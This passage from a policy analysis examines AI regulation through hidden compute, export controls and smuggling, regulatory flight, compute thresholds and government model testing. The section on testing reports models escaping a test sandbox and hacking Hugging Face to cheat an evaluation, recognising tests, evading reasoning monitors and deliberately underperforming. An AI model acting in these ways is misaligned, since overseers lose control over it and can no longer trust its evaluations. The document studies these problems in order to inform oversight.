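| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Resembles many ordinary commercial buildings | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Has unusually heavy cooling for its size | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | Large industrial site | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

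The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts is thin. It comes mainly from one program for classifying satellite images, which identified every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found no public assessment of how well such images work in general for identifying data centres. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

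On these figures, a secret project could not easily hide the roughly 64,000 H100s it would need to match GPT-6 Astra's training run. But it could train models that lag behind those of the leading companies, since 1,000 H100s could repeat the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about 100 days. This estimate excludes the experiments Moonshot ran beforehand and any help it got from distillation.

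Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think that if someone were, governments could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Sales records set a rough upper limit on how much could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100 equivalents to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the untraced number to about a million.

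The limit will also become less useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If training methods also improve threefold a year, a 10-megawatt building can do the equivalent of 4.8 times as much training each year, or about 110 times as much after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden computers would be the first part of an international agreement to fail. Tracking new chips from the factory should work for longer, because there are few factories. If it does work, inspectors will only need to search for chips that companies sold before the agreement began.

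Once inspectors have found a data centre, they may be able to tell from its power use whether it is training a model. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Earlier researchers clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable and used the readings to tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, though some countermeasures defeated this method. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a more realistic arrangement, in which inspectors can meter only a rack of chips or a whole building, and finds the pattern harder to detect.

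How long staff would keep such a secret depends on who employs them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which Joy took as his model, and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A closed state can evidently hide a large project for years, but a company in an open society would find this harder because any unhappy employee could go to a journalist or the police.

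### Training spread over many sites

Data centres would be harder to find if developers could train a leading model on many small groups of computers. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which is why companies put them close together. Newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how large companies can use them to link their own data centres, as Google did for some Gemini models, and how volunteers or small firms can use them to pool their computers over the internet with nobody in charge.

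Spreading a training run across a company's own sites does little to hide them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would draw an average of more than 800 megawatts each, far above the minimum size that satellites can detect. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

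Developers could evade inspectors by pooling computers over the internet, but such training runs are still far smaller than those at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, the largest models trained this way, by Pluralis Research, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, used about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier model such as xAI's Grok 4. That is a gap of a little over four years at the rate the largest training runs have been growing. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Erdil calls the internet too slow and unreliable for frontier training, but thinks a group of small data centres might manage it. Many proposals for monitoring AI would stop working if the gap closed, so regulators have good reason to measure it every year.

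### American chip controls since 2022

The United States restricts chip sales to China in order to keep its lead in AI and to slow China's military use of it. The table lists the main changes. The entries up to August 2025 draw largely on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

| Date | What the US government did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Tighter |
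| October 2023 | Extended the rule to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the limits | Tighter |
| 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip sales to most countries and the weights of the most advanced closed models | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
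| May 2025 | Dropped the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds | Looser |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

Some of the leakage was legal. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its language models. The government took a year to close this loophole.

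The H200 rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), capped sales of the chip to China at half of its American sales. It also required an independent American laboratory to test each shipment and buyers to screen remote users. But Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching China in September 2026. China had its own reasons for not buying them. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Beijing was encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary".

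These reversals make the controls hard to learn from, because the policy rarely stayed the same long enough to show its full effect. The controls also restrict a rival's supplies, so they offer evidence of how much gets past a restriction but little evidence of whether a developer would relocate to avoid a law on its own work.

### Smuggled and rented chips

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

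Indictments and news reports describe smuggling cases that add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, although courts have not yet ruled on most of them. The rest of Epoch AI's estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Its central guess is that about a quarter is detected, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI also made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The first method gave about 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second about 700,000, but the two are not fully independent because they share some sources.

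The American think tank CNAS (2025) had estimated the figure for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a very wide range. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds a clue from customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Kurzweil's prediction that restrictions would create an underground was therefore right about chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, the trade tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the United States had tightened the rules. But this underground looks different from the one he and More described. Two alleged schemes account for most of the chips in the known cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. (Large schemes are also easier to notice, so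 small dealers may matter more than the known cases suggest.)

Chinese companies could also use American chips legally by renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia, so in this case a restriction did move work abroad. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department responded on 16 November 2026 by requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify the final users. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that sellers need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. The rule came four years after the first controls. A government can extend its restrictions to work that moves abroad, at least when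 it controls the chips, but this may take a long time.

### Did the controls slow China?

China has much less computing power than the United States. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, 18 per cent of Colossus 2's, so Horinger uses about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of computing. A site at Ulanqab that ByteDance may use is about 50 per cent larger than Horinger, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Analysts estimated the capacity of both sites partly from satellite images, which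 shows that outsiders can study sites of this size even in a country that does not admit inspectors.

The supply of chips explains much of the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia produces the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic as the four-year-old H100. Huawei is mainly short of fast memory, which the American controls cover. About a third of its 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. If it could use only Chinese fast memory, its output might stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

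The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* takes such figures as proof that the controls are working. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

Others think the controls helped create a competitor. CSIS cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. In September 2026, Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site will be about a gigawatt in size and may begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called the shift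 to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America.

If each of those chips is half as fast as an H100, 160,000 of them could perform 10²⁷ operations in about seven months. DeepSeek could then match the training run of GPT-6 Astra about a year and a half after OpenAI released it. The real delay would probably be longer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

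Chinese chips already do a good deal of the work of running finished models, which is easier than training them. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). How much training Chinese chips do is less clear. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, treats this claim as still needing to be checked against engineering estimates.

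Controls can give Chinese chip makers a larger share of their home market and still leave the country with less computing power overall. It is hard to say how much of the growth in Chinese chip making the controls caused. In 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, China set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry, and it discouraged purchases of American chips even after Washington allowed them. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to follow an existing policy.

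The controls have had less effect on the quality of China's best models. These trail the leading American models by months, while Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years. Smuggled and rented chips, better methods and distillation help explain why the models are less far behind. The chip shortage may do more to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, though lower prices must explain part of that gap.

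Hardware scarcity may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the limits on hardware to greater interest in efficient training and the recent boom in open models. If that is right, a policy meant to keep AI computing out of China also encouraged Chinese companies to publish models that anyone can use, which none of the early writers predicted.

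### Companies that threatened to leave

Evidence on whether developers flee laws on their own work has to come from places that regulate AI companies, because the chip controls cannot provide it. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, but two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI did block ChatGPT in Italy that spring, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It made changes and restored the service about four weeks later.

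In 2024, Meta withheld image-capable versions of its Llama models from European companies and developers, blaming unpredictable regulation. It objected mainly to data protection law, which limited its use of Europeans' posts for training. Europeans lost access to a product, but Meta continued its research and did not move a laboratory to escape the law.

Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, warned that it would drive companies and engineers out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so their warning was never tested. California passed a milder law the following year, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters there. This is only weak evidence that regulation doesn't drive companies away, because the law mainly requires them to publish safety plans and report incidents, which gives them little reason to leave.

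Whether a company can escape a law by moving also depends on how the law is written. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company trained it, so a developer can escape the law only by giving up European customers. Kurzweil and More were thinking of research bans, which apply where the researchers work, so a company could escape one by moving its laboratory. The risk of companies moving is a more serious objection to such bans, and no major AI power has tried one.

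The clearest case of a company that did move is Manus, which makes an AI agent. It raised money from an American investor in 2025 and moved its headquarters from China to Singapore that summer. American rules limit investment in some Chinese AI companies, and a base in Singapore also made it easier to sell to the rest of the world. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December, and the following month China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. Manus, a small company with few chips of its own, could relocate within months, but a company that trains frontier models would also have to move its computing or rent it elsewhere.

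Moving AI development abroad would be difficult if the United States objected. The United States and China have about 82 per cent of the AI computing power that chip makers have supplied since 2022, so a developer that left both would be limited to countries that share the other 18 per cent. Most of those countries buy chips covered by American export law. To stop a company from escaping a safety law, a president could refuse licences for the chips it needed abroad, although no president has used export controls in this way.

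### States that want to keep AI at home

On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use by foreigners through a website or app. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

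The early writers usually pictured AI research moving from a country that restricted it to one that welcomed it, and gave less thought to governments that would try to stop it from leaving. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed American models, and China's draft would do something similar for Chinese technology. If both countries adopt and enforce such rules, developers will find it harder to escape regulation at home by moving their models abroad.

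The same rules also show why governments might not regulate AI strictly. Washington and Beijing restrict exports largely because each wants an advantage over the other, so each will hesitate to slow its own companies. The evidence supports this part of McGinnis's argument best. A strict American law could help China even if no researchers moved there, because Chinese companies are only months behind.

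### Tests that would settle the question

A blind trial could show how well governments can find hidden projects. One team would choose real data centres of 1 to 100 megawatts. A second team, not told how many there were, would search for them using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales. The share of sites the second team missed at each size would replace a limit that is now based on four small sites. The trial would still reveal little about how well governments could find a site that a hostile state was actively hiding.

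Random audits would narrow estimates of AI chip smuggling. If inspectors visited a sample of buyers and counted their chips, they could calculate how many had disappeared instead of guessing what fraction of smugglers get caught. The US Senate is considering a bill that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, and this tracking would provide much of the necessary data.

The H200 rule offers a partial test of whether the controls built up Huawei. Suppose Chinese companies could buy H200s freely, and their government stopped discouraging them from buying American chips. If they then cancelled their Huawei orders, the controls had been protecting Huawei from competition. If they kept buying from Huawei, its growth probably owed more to Chinese policy or to fear of future controls.

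To measure whether regulation drives AI research abroad, researchers need a law that is expensive for developers to follow, with a threshold that covers some companies and exempts others. They could record where each company trains its models and where its senior researchers live, starting before the government announces the law and continuing for several years. If the covered companies moved more of their work abroad than the exempt ones, the early writers would have been right that regulation drives research away. If the covered companies only delayed products in the regulated market, the law would have hurt customers there without driving research abroad.

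## Have regulators proved too slow or incompetent?

The US Congress has been as slow as the early critics expected, and by December 2026 it had passed no law on frontier models. California and the European Union have done more. Lawmakers require developers to publish safety plans, test their models and report accidents, and have mostly avoided the "unbreakable" design rules that Yudkowsky predicted in 2001. But he was right that no law with requirements a court can check would guarantee a safe AI, and testing has become harder because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

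### From proposal to enforcement

| Date | Government | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EU | The European Commission proposed the AI Act |
| October 2023 | US | President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests |
| August 2024 | EU | The AI Act entered into force, with most duties to follow later |
| January 2025 | US | President Trump revoked Biden's order |
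| August 2025 | EU | Duties on general-purpose models began, but the Commission could not yet enforce them |
| September 2025 | California | The governor signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York | The governor signed the RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | EU | Amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 |
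| August 2026 | EU | The Commission gained powers to inspect general-purpose models and fine their developers |
| December 2026 | US | Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of them law |

The European Union took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable rules for the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, which would be about 5,000-fold over that period. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were, but ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months later, had no single use. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the member states and the Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models.

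The EU then postponed part of the law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the member states gave the amendments final approval at the end of June. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standards in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said the EU had only given itself more time.

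The rules for the most advanced models, which matter most to anyone worried about superintelligence, kept to their timetable. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. National governments did worse. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement.

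American presidents have acted faster than legislatures, but their rules don't last. Biden issued his executive order on AI seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. The Trump administration has since built controls of its own, which the next president could also drop. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before a model's release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. It also reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

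Congress has introduced many AI bills but enacted none. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three further proposals in the Senate, including one to ban superintelligence, had no date for a vote. The strongest of the December proposals is a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. At recent rates, the computation used in the largest training runs would grow about 11-fold in that time.

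Legislatures working on the same problem have moved at very different speeds, so the nature of lawmaking cannot be the only cause of delay. California passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. Congress has had more than three years since GPT-4, and disagreement has held it back more than lack of time. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), a California senator said he was not sure all his colleagues had been learning about the dangers as he had.

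To judge speed fairly, researchers could record when a model first showed each dangerous ability that a law addresses and when a rule on it took effect, then check whether the rule arrived before open-weight models had the same ability. Since open-weight models are three to ten months behind the leading models, a law that takes effect 18 months after it passes would usually be too late for a danger that was already visible at passage, while a rule already in force when the danger appeared would be in time.

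### Is progress slow enough for the law to follow?

Nobody has yet seen a hard takeoff. AI advanced from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026 in many steps over three and a half years, and governments could watch each step. A hard takeoff could still come if AI starts doing most of the work of improving AI. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind gave two different impressions of how close that is.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Parts of the work were being automated, but people remained involved. In an interview on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported the interview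 alongside figures from the October report. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement had risen from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

Both statements could be true. Suppose that writing code takes 30 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The project now takes 70 + 3 = 73 per cent as long, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.37. The rest of the time goes on choosing experiments, waiting for chips to run them and interpreting the results. AI could be a major factor in a laboratory's progress in this way without causing a sudden jump. It might also be making up for the remaining problems being harder once the easy ones are solved, in which case progress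 would stay on its old trend.

The two statements also had different audiences. In a safety report, a company has to state whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and it may prefer to find that the model has not. In an interview about new products, the head of a laboratory has reason to present it as moving fast. The four Gemini 4 models that Google launched between 13 October and 18 November are weak evidence either way, because a company can release one advance as several models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that spending alone could account for much of the progress.

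An experiment inside an AI laboratory would distinguish between these explanations. Managers could randomly assign research teams either the newest AI model or one from a year earlier, give each team the same number of chips, and compare how long they took to reach the same result. If the newest model made teams twice as fast, they could do three years of research at the older pace during an 18-month wait for a law to take effect. Companies could publish the measured speedup every quarter to give lawmakers some warning.

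The SAFE AI Act would partly prepare regulators for a sudden change. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, while the ordinary rules would take 18 months. The Act would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This is close to preparing rules in advance, an option that Goertzel and Pitt overlooked in 2012.

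### What the rules say

Yudkowsky predicted that any AI regulation Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Congress has adopted none, so his forecast can't yet be tested directly. The closest evidence comes from bills in Congress and other governments' laws.

| Law or proposal | What developers must do |
|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Tell the government about very large training runs, how they protect the model and how it did in safety tests |
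| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems |
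| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Submit to outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Admit government evaluators, meet federal standards and accept liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

None of these specifies what goals a developer should give an AI or how to build them in. The nine practices that the EU bans outright, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, are ways of using AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or reading employees' emotions at work. Under the rules that Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes, developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of losing human control, but they can choose how.

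Yudkowsky was right about what appeals to legislators, since several have proposed a kill switch, the closest thing to his "nonremovable" feature. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to make developers of AI systems keep "the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A Republican senator planned a similar bill in September, and the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would also have required a means of full shutdown.

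He was less right about the damage regulation would do. He feared rules that would change how an AI reasons about its goals and make its designers' mistakes permanent. A shutdown rule applies to the developer's servers and staff and doesn't change the AI's design. It is useful for a closed model that misbehaves in an ordinary way, but it might give false comfort, since it would do nothing about copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, or about an AI that had hidden its intentions until it could no longer be stopped.

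The laws may have turned out differently from Yudkowsky's forecast partly because nobody could write the rules he had in mind. In 2001 people imagined an AI's goals as statements that a programmer typed in and a law could dictate. A modern model has billions of trained parameters, and no legislator or engineer can insert an Asimov law among them. California instead lets each large developer write its own safety plan and penalises developers that break theirs. This avoids committing everyone to one theory, which was another of Yudkowsky's worries, but it also lets a careless company write a weak plan and obey it.

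California's penalties are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

Yudkowsky's fear that rules would make AI less safe could be tested case by case. Engineers at AI companies could report, anonymously if necessary, any time a law made them choose a design they thought more dangerous, and one well-documented case would support him. Researchers could find out whether the laws do any good by comparing companies' safety plans from before and after January 2026, and by checking whether a stronger plan would have prevented the incidents that companies report to California.

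### Why compute thresholds age

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold, based on the total number of operations used in training, whereas Hibbard's draft used a machine's speed. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶, and California and New York adopted the same number. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

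Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, using the standard formula 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put it above the European threshold and below the American one. A test of dangerous abilities would be a better guide to risk, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

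However, the number is a poor guide to ability. The table uses the training compute estimates given earlier, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Operations in training | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Nearly 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes |

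Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, scored almost the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, but only GPT-5 crosses the European regulatory threshold.

As spending grows, a fixed computation threshold covers more developers every year, many of them far from the frontier. It also misses a growing number of powerful models, because better methods let developers train them with computation below the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years and one month.

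Staying under the threshold is not expensive either. On H100 chips averaging a third of their top speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 4 million chip-hours, or roughly $8 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A developer can also improve a model without adding much to the operation count, by distilling a stronger one or letting the finished model reason longer before it answers.

The EU planned for some of this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence, such as the model's number of business users, points to serious risk. In California a state agency must recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. A revenue test has a different weakness, because it exempts developers with little revenue even if their models are dangerous.

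Government testers already have most of what they need to check whether the training-compute thresholds still work. They could give every leading model the same tests of dangerous abilities and measure how well training compute predicts the scores. If models below a threshold regularly scored as high as models above it, lawmakers could keep the threshold as an early warning and use test results to decide which duties apply.

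### What government testers can find out

Yudkowsky doubted in 2001 that an inspector could check what mattered about an AI, and no government then employed anyone to try. Britain set up what is now AISI in 2023, and the United States created the body that became CAISI soon afterwards. Both began by testing models with the companies' agreement. They have shown that public employees can measure dangerous abilities well, as AISI did for cyberattacks. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although doing so took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier.

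The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers and fewer people. It can demand documents and access to a model, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. They had used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who had guided the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The office's powers had not yet taken effect, so the episode is little evidence of how it will use them. But it shows that outsiders may depend on a developer's honesty to learn of accidents inside its laboratory.

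The proposals in Congress differ on who should do the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were used, even internally. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations. Private testers can probably hire faster and pay more, but they will want the companies' future business. Government testers avoid that conflict of interest, but the agency would have to keep enough of them.

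A harder problem is how to interpret tests of behaviour, as opposed to tests of ability. A model that helps a tester build a working cyberattack has the ability to do so, but one that behaves well in a test may behave well in general or may have recognised the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had announced that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which could mean that it behaves better or that it recognises simulations more often.

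If a tester runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no bad behaviour, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. But if the model recognises 90 per cent of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 1 per cent. For a model that carries out a million tasks a day, that raises the limit from about 1,000 bad actions a day to about 10,000. If the model recognises every trial, the tests provide no evidence about how it acts in real use.

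Regulation could make this worse. A developer that needs clean results to win approval has reason to keep training a model until it passes, and that training may teach the model what tests look like. Yudkowsky's comparison with code that only looks modular fits this danger. The remedy is to keep some tests secret from developers and forbid training on the rest, though a tester would struggle to prove that a company had broken that rule. Google's October report includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of weapons risks, so at least one leading developer looks for the problem.

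Early critics said no law could guarantee that AI would behave safely, and no current law does. A law can still make accidents rarer, so AI testers are best judged by how many faults they find.

An institute's ability to detect hidden dangers in a model can be measured. A laboratory could secretly train a dangerous habit into some copies of a model and leave others normal. The institute would then have a fixed amount of time and computing to identify the altered copies. If it found nine out of ten and rarely flagged a normal one, governments could reasonably base approval on its judgement. If it did little better than chance, a licence would show only that the paperwork was in order. Testers could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use. This would show how much the two differ for ordinary misbehaviour, but not how the model would act in a rare situation with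 high stakes.

### Trusting the developers

Instead of regulation, the early critics wanted to rely on the good judgement of the leading researchers and on informal pressure from people who understood the subject. Few binding rules applied to developers before 2025, so they have had years to show how well this works.

The leading developers take safety seriously enough to spend money on it. They publish long reports on new models, let outsiders test them and disclose faults that they could have hidden. Yudkowsky's hope that the most advanced projects would care about safety therefore had some basis. He also expected careful projects to lose little speed, but the companies keep asking for agreements that would bind their rivals too, which suggests that care slows them more than he expected.

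The agreements governments have signed are vague. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". This wording leaves each company to decide when testing is appropriate, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken the promise. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

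OpenAI went further three weeks later. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. As a yardstick they offered perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

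exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*).

A model that gave every actual token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

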